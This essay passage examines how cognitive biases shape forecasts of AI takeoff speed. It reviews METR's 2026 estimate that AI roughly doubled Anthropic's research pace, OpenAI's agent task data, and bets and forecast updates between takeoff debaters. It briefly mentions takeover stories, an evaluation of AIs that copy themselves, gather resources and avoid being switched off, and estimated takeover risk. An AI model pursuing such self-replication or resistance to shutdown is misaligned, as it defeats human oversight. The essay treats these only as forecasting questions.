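*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge a story to be more probable when it has extra details, although adding details can't make it more probable. This error is known as the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory also ranked the combined description as more probable on average. When Tversky and Kahneman described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

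They also ran an experiment closer to the takeoff dispute, questioning 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a fall in oil consumption, and 245 students had answered similar questions that April. The averages below are geometric means.

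| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

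Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and that this high figure raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. They think the oil question showed a smaller effect than the diplomatic one because a fall in oil consumption already makes people think of prices.

Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a businessman under police investigation. Of those given the statement that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure was 50% among students whose version added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. In their experience, such additions raise estimates most when they explain the event, seem fairly likely and wouldn't have occurred to the reader.

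The best parts of takeover stories fit that description. Few people think of laboratories that make proteins to order until they read Yudkowsky's story, after which using one seems an obvious step for an AI. Gwern's hour-by-hour timetable adds many more such details.

It isn't clear, though, which group of forecasters was wrong about the diplomatic crisis. Separate groups answered the two questions, so people asked only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland. Their 0.14% may have been too low, rather than the other group's 0.47% too high. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is weak evidence for choosing between a chance of about one in 700 and one in 200. Similarly, readers who learn from a story that there is a feasible route they had overlooked have a good reason to raise their estimate of a hard takeoff, but they would be wrong to think the story more likely than its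 ending.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason is that a plan made of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. In a takeover story, each step sounds reasonable, while each way it could go wrong (a late delivery, a suspicious technician, a design that doesn't fold) seems too minor to mention. Listing those failures would help correct this impression, which is one practical reason to use stories and lists together.

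Readers can also check themselves by estimating the chance of a hard takeoff by any route before estimating that of a particular story. The estimate for the story should be no higher than the first. Explaining this rule may not be enough to make people follow it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 students about a bet on sequences of coloured die rolls, 76% accepted the argument that a sequence can't be more probable than a shorter one contained in it, but a similar argument was much less effective with the Linda problem. Takeoff stories are probably more like the Linda problem than the dice bet, since they have a character whose behaviour seems to fit.

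Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* describes a 1981 experiment in which 68% of participants thought Ronald Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut federal support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. He has still used detailed stories to argue for a fast takeoff, which is consistent if he offers them only as examples of what is possible.

### Imagining an outcome

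Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even without an argument for it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did students who imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the victory they imagined, but this made no difference to their predictions.

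Unlike the forecasters who read about Poland, these students received no new information, so the change in their expectations is harder to defend as learning. Carter won, so the exercise happened to push one group towards the right answer. For takeoff stories, the more worrying result is that explanations added nothing to the effect, because a reader who skips all the technical references in Gwern's story might be as strongly affected as one who checks them.

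In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but imagining it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Imagining an outcome may affect expectations of a memorable event more than estimates of a quantity, though the lack of an effect in one experiment is weak evidence for this. If it does, a story could make someone expect a takeover without changing their estimate of how fast AI research will go.

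Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event as likely when they can easily imagine it. The heuristic can also make people underestimate the chance of something new. Slovic and colleagues cite research on people living on flood plains, who seemed unable to picture floods larger than any they had experienced. As an example of the opposite error, they describe the debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists who publicly raised its remote risks soon regretted doing so, because frightening speculation attracted the most publicity and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

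Each side of the takeoff dispute can therefore accuse the other of this bias. Sceptics can say that science fiction has made a sudden takeover easy to picture. Believers can answer that nobody has experienced an intelligence explosion, so people picture the future as a continuation of what they know. We can't tell from the experiments which influence is stronger for a particular person.

### Would the same effects appear in the takeoff dispute?

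None of these classic experiments asked about AI takeoff or tested people who had debated it for years. Most participants gave quick answers about subjects they had little reason to study, and heard no objections. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already thought about the main mechanisms and heard objections to them. That might protect them from some effects of format, but the results from the forecasters in Istanbul and the mechanics show that expertise alone doesn't remove those effects.

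Researchers could adapt the car experiment by giving one group of AI specialists a list of seven bottlenecks and another group only four of them. Both lists would end with "anything else", and the specialists would estimate how likely each entry is to be the main limit on AI research. If the group with the shorter list allowed properly for the three missing bottlenecks, its probability for "anything else" would be higher by the total that the other group gave to those three. A separate experiment could compare people who read *AI 2027* with people who don't, to measure whether the story changes the probability they give to a takeoff within a year by any route.

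Estimates of duration need to be tested separately from estimates of probability. Earlier research had found that people expect a task to take longer after dividing it into parts. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking estimates of task duration*, found in three studies that dividing a task can lengthen the estimate, shorten it or leave it unchanged, depending on which parts people name and where those parts come in the sequence. Naming unusual parts that take a long time makes the task seem longer. A forecaster who divides the path from software to factories into permits, construction and repairs may therefore expect a slower takeoff than one who divides it into designs, orders and deliveries.

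## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess how much AI would speed up research, using surveys of a few friends and AI researchers to help. By late 2026, AI companies were using their own models so heavily that researchers could look for the effect in company records. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

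METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

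METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Research usually has diminishing returns, and AI progress had depended heavily on growing computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

### An index built from hundreds of tests

No single benchmark can show an acceleration for long, because scores flatten out as they approach 100%. Anthropic therefore combines many benchmarks in its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the theory assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

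1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The analyst estimates all these quantities together from the table of scores. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ten more points of capability raise that to 73%, the next ten to 88% and the next ten to 95%. Steady progress on the index therefore looks like slowing progress on any one benchmark, and harder benchmarks take over as the easy ones stop being informative.

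Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so nobody can compare Anthropic's index scores directly with the published ones. To detect an acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the index scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

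METR estimated this ratio at 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The ratio of recent to earlier progress can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was underestimated. If the index rose by 19 points in the past year and by 10 points a year before that, the ratio is 1.9. If Anthropic had understated its earlier progress and the true rate was 13.6 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Its two possible explanations are that Anthropic understated its early progress and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.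 Other choices of method give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval, which is based on a single set of choices.

The index also favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. The difference can be large. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known coding benchmark's tests. But the index could also understate the acceleration, since METR has evidence that it sometimes rose more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

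### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This estimate has to rely on judgment because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against.

The obvious alternative explanation was computing power. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might account for the jump. Training compute contributes to progress, but growth at its old rate should produce progress at about the old pace, so it can explain a doubled pace only if its growth sped up. METR had Anthropic's training records and is confident that no such change caused the acceleration. That conclusion covers only training, so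 extra computing power for experiments could still have helped.

New ideas from people are harder to rule out as a cause of faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that approach, so progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Anthropic likewise credited human research for the jump in ability that came with an early version of Mythos, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025 and thinks AI's share has grown since.

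The 80% guess implies that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen to 1.2 times its old level, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure to filter their simulations. If AI caused only half of the increase, the multiplier is about 1.3. Both multipliers omit whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

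Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to conclusions drawn from a small staff survey, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

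Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

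A simple version of such a calculation assumes that researchers keep dividing their time between coding and other work as before, and that output is proportional to code raised to the power α, where α is coding's share of the value of research. Eight times as much code then gives 8^α times as much output, which is 2.8 times if coding makes up half of the value, 2 times if a third, and 1.5 times if a fifth. Nobody has measured this share, and the answer also depends on the quality of the code.

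Much of the apparent conflict disappears once each figure is matched to what it covers:

| Measure at Anthropic | Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls | 12 | Each person's own work, as they estimate it |
| Code merged per person per day | 8 | Quantity of code |
| Kwa's inference from the code | Over 2 | One researcher's total output |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 | Progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes |
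| AI's part of a doubling, on METR's 80% guess | 1.7 | The same progress, from AI alone |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | Progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes |

Staff may misjudge how much AI increases their productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as AI being as useful as having all technical employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Its author thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models achieve this. Even when individuals do work faster, the company can gain only a little, because they still share the same computers.

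Suppose AI makes half of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole process then runs 1.8 times as fast, and further improvement in the first half can never raise the total speed-up above a limit of 2. Suppose instead that AI makes three quarters of the process three times as fast. The total speed-up is 2, much the same as before, but the limit is 4. The figure METR measured fits both cases, so it doesn't determine how near the limit is.

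### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

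The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material removed. This matters more for takeoff speed than the loss of any detail about the past year, since bottlenecks determine what happens next. METR wrote that it saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. The strength of that conclusion depends on how likely METR was to recognise an obstacle, which readers can't judge without the analysis.

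Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. The redactions are a reason for outsiders to widen the range of their estimates rather than raise or lower them.

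Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the concern is a race between companies, but it also means the public is less likely to see the best evidence about what drives the loop.

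Critics also pointed to Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

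"Not yet by a factor of 2" is compatible with 1.97, but most readers would imagine something much lower. The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of 2 as a "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already passed 2. If only AI's contribution counts, Anthropic is slightly below 2 under the 80% guess, at about 1.7, but the true figure could be well above or below that.

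### OpenAI's delegated tasks

METR's study tests whether AI assistance can speed up a whole company's progress, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had to assume. It mostly doesn't test whether AI can do the research without people. METR's interviewees said that AI mainly assisted human researchers, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

OpenAI has published more about that step. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, finished the research tasks that its staff gave them:

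| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

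An agent can watch training runs overnight so that nobody has to stay up, but a company can't train a new model until someone has also built the infrastructure and chosen what to train. In a list of speedups by task, the low figures may therefore be a better guide to the overall pace than the high ones.

OpenAI cautioned that the improvement since March might partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. If agents always completed 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% would raise overall success from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, and researchers may well have delegated harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, in which case the agents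 improved by more than the table shows. Giving old and new agents the same set of tasks would show how much the agents themselves improved.

Use of the agents grew quickly. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth by use each used at least $23,000 worth a day. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the work done by each researcher's agents per calendar day rose elevenfold, from half an eight-hour working day to 5.7 such days. Working time is an input to research, and an earlier OpenAI report, from September, warned that the company's overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

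In one survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers to separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its people. If losing 30% of its computing power reduces a team's output by at most 30%, someone willing to give up that much but no more is assuming that the agents multiply output by at most about 1.4 (1/0.7). The answers are hypothetical, and staff may have named less than they would actually give up. Still, they suggest a much smaller effect than the 12-fold gains in Anthropic's polls, perhaps because people had to think about what they would lose.

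OpenAI's progress in capability also looks less dramatic than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's index, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. This increase isn't fairly comparable with METR's 1.9, because Epoch AI's period begins after the first reasoning models appeared, while METR's baseline starts earlier, in March 2024. Still, OpenAI's smaller increase makes it risky to treat Anthropic's doubling as the pace of the whole industry.

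The figures also suggest that AI models do better on benchmarks than in daily work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the early Mythos model's index score into a task length and estimated that the model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 87 hours. Six months later, OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in their researchers' real work. The two companies use different models, and 87 hours is an extrapolation, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' use of tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than most work. Anthropic has the strongest evidence of acceleration, but outsiders can check its everyday results least because it has published less detail than OpenAI or Google about how its staff use AI. Naam makes little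 use of its data for the same reason.

### Who has the ideas?

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the specialists in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Specialists in the later stages of training, and in safety, still credited people with all the ideas.

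These are recollections from a few people, who may misremember who thought of what. But they concern the step that the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast calls research taste, and two months is a short time for the answers to change. One researcher said they had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. According to Infobae, others said that the agents still lack research taste and produce sloppy work that people must review closely before scaling it up.

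The records from Anthropic and OpenAI partly support Christiano's claim that a worse version of self-improving AI will come first and improve AI more slowly. AI already speeds up research, though people still supply most of the ideas. The records don't show how long this stage will last, or whether the pace would jump once AI could also supply good ideas.

### What experiments could settle

A doubled pace today does not show whether the feedback loop will sustain itself. Suppose AI has already doubled the speed of research at two companies, and the next generation of models would double it again. At the first company, that generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, so it arrives in three quarters of the time. At the second, it needs three times as much research, so it takes 1.5 times as long. METR would measure the same speedup at both companies this year. Telling them apart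 requires estimating r, the returns to research effort, by measuring over several generations how much research each one took and how much it sped up research on the next.

The data provide even less evidence on the impact question. A higher score on graded software tasks doesn't shorten the time needed to build a factory or a power line, and neither METR nor OpenAI set out to measure how quickly research gains turn into economic output.

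Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the debate over a software-only explosion, in which AI improves its software on a fixed stock of computers, needs experiments. Company records are a poor substitute because research labour and computing power have both been growing, which makes their effects hard to separate. An experimenter could separate them by giving the same research problem to comparable teams, or to different numbers of copies of one AI, and varying their computing budgets independently.

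Such an experiment should need only a modest number of teams. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and the experimenter multiplies only labour by ten. Output rises 4.3-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2, 3.2-fold if it is 1 and 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. The difference between the last two results should be large enough to detect at that scale, and it separates the case where more AI researchers can keep raising output from the case where limited computing power soon holds back progress. Finding a measure of research output that the teams can't game would be harder.

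A second experiment would test how many improvements that researchers found with small models still work in models ten or a hundred times larger. The more of them work, the less a fixed stock of computers would hold research back. An outside group could afford tests at the lower end of that range, but only the leading companies have the computing power to test at the scale where the answer matters most.

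METR and OpenAI both observed companies at work instead of assigning different budgets to different teams. OpenAI asked researchers about the trade-off between giving up computing power and giving up colleagues, but their answers show only what they expect to happen. OpenAI could measure the actual effect of losing computing power by taking 30% of it away from a randomly chosen half of its teams for three months.

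## Whether structured debates, bets and new data have changed minds

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagree about takeoff, spent a good deal of time in an online chat looking for something to bet on. Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky understood progress better, Yudkowsky should be able to win on some question before takeoff.

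Yudkowsky doubted that he and Christiano would find much to bet on. He said that in his own scenario, business goes on as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, while in Christiano's, smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. Both men would therefore forecast by extending straight lines until quite late. For example, Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output, which Yudkowsky expected to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. If output had doubled in four years, that would have counted heavily against Yudkowsky, but as long as it didn't, neither man had lost.

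Christiano and Yudkowsky also wanted to predict different things. Christiano was willing to forecast revenue, investment and benchmark scores. He guessed, for instance, that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would roughly double each year rather than grow tenfold. Yudkowsky wanted to know when an AI would first do something startling, and he didn't see how to predict that from smooth curves. Christiano answered that if the two of them agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky couldn't later cite those years as support for his view. That is correct, and for the same reason gradualists couldn't cite them as support for theirs.

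### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question to forecast: whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano's first guess was about a 1% chance of a gold by 2024, and he then gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. Yudkowsky doubled the 8% shown on the forecasting site Metaculus and gave at least 16%. Christiano then looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%, according to his statement quoted in the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

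If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's would double, because he had given that outcome twice the probability. Forecasters call this one bit of evidence. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by a factor of only 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. A commenter on Christiano's post about the bet, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, converted these stakes into play money. If each man started with 1,000, Yudkowsky would lead by 1,333 to 667 after a gold, and Christiano would lead by 1,037 to 963 without one.

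Yudkowsky won the bet with Christiano. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher's July 2025 announcement that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the same rules as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. The two men had never fully agreed on a deadline. Christiano wanted the bet to cover only an AI built before the contest, according to the market's page, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025. The result appears to meet both deadlines.

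Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30% to about 50%. Few people in this dispute have committed themselves so clearly before seeing the evidence. The second change is harder to justify than the first. The medal showed that human researchers had taught AI mathematics sooner than he expected, which is only indirect evidence about how fast AI would improve once it did the research.

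One bit is also a small update. Someone who thought Christiano's general picture was four times as likely as Yudkowsky's should now think it is twice as likely as Yudkowsky's. Christiano calculated during the chat that if he gave events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave them 12%, he would have to win eight such bets in a row to double the odds of his view relative to Yudkowsky's. He had hoped to make many bets, but they agreed on only this one.

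### Searching for better questions

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people from opposing sides work together on a more systematic search for what divided them, a format it calls an adversarial collaboration. The median chance they gave that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned group, who were AI experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible.

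Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would report an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

The study concerned catastrophe rather than takeoff speed, and its sample of 22 people was small. But one result suggests that speed was a large part of the disagreement. When the Institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many of the sceptics seem to have doubted that so much could happen by 2100.

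The Institute also developed conditional trees, a method for finding informative questions. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change their probability of some final outcome. The expert then assumes that event has happened and names a later event that would most change the new probability. Repeating this for each branch produces a tree of questions with a probability at every fork.

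A dramatic question can be less useful than a dull one. Suppose someone gives a hard takeoff a 30% chance:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Hard takeoff if "yes" | Hard takeoff if "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 50% | 35% | 25% | 5 points |
| Dramatic | 2% | 80% | 29% | 2 points |

The dramatic answer would change this person's estimate by 50 points, but it will probably never happen. In the Institute's test, experts and superforecasters wrote 75 questions about AI risk. Those with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were, so the comparison shows which answers they expected to learn from, but not whether anyone later changed their mind.

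In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. Most of those who answered thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being right.

An average like this is weak evidence about whether the mechanism works. If half the researchers answer 90% and half answer 10%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Averaging many answers cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones, and few people who train neural networks have studied the returns to research effort. Wording also matters a lot. In the same survey, two descriptions that mean nearly the same thing got answers 69 years apart. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of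 being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

### Agreement in 2025

Four years after the discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky, a second pair of opponents had the same trouble. In April 2025, *AI 2027* appeared and the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but gradual because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools.

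That July, two of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent a two-day workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. The two teams and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini then published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that most existing benchmarks would soon stop being hard for AI, and that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025.

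Both teams accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do virtually everything that top human experts do. They also accepted that such an AI would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed it within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their view would have failed in that case. They don't expect it because they think reaching this level requires real-world feedback, which limits the pace. The *AI 2027* team expects automated research to remove that limit. So the two teams disagreed about one of the obstacles listed earlier, and evidence about it might come only late in the process.

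Some of the forecasts the two teams shared have held up poorly. Both expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Because a person was involved, this may not count as fully independent discovery, but the forecast still looks too cautious. Since both teams made it, its failure is little evidence for either side.

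### November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed brought the largest public change of forecasts so far. Kokotajlo had seen an even chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought such an AI was likely to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named the METR report as the biggest single reason. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed.

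Their forecasts had also moved in the other direction, toward later dates. According to Asterisk, Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared and 2030 by the time of the joint statement, while Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035. Revisions in both directions are reassuring in one respect, because forecasters who always revise in the same direction could have predicted their next revision.

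Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Part of that progress comes from growth in computing power, which had not sped up. If computing power and better software each supplied half of the old pace, software now has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling its output with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

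Cotra notes that this figure is close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's staff polls. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because her figure depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. If labour counts for two thirds of research output, tripling that output takes about five times as much labour, and if it counts for one third, 27 times as much. The calculation also assumes that unusual growth in computing power for experiments did not help. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. Her most striking claim, that superintelligence could follow within a year, comes from an extrapolation she calls naive.

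Davidson separated two conclusions that others ran together. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he made a strong change towards AI research becoming fully automated soon, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He divided the feedback loop into three steps:

| Step | How METR's finding changed his view |
|---|---|
| A more capable AI does more research work | Much stronger than he had thought |
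| More research work raises total research effort, despite limited computing power | Slightly stronger |
| More research effort produces a more capable AI | Slightly stronger |

On the second step, Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that computing power will hold research back, since a tight bottleneck should already have prevented the doubling. But a looser bottleneck could still take effect later, a possibility he had always found more plausible. He also points out that anyone who accepts the doubling has to revise at least one step. If AI didn't do the extra research, progress must have become easier for some other reason, such as new training methods. His analysis is probably the most useful response for the dispute over speed, because much of the other discussion that month concerned when a takeoff would start.

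### Christiano's new forecast

Christiano's new estimates attracted attention because he had argued for gradual progress longer and more carefully than almost anyone. In a podcast interview on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

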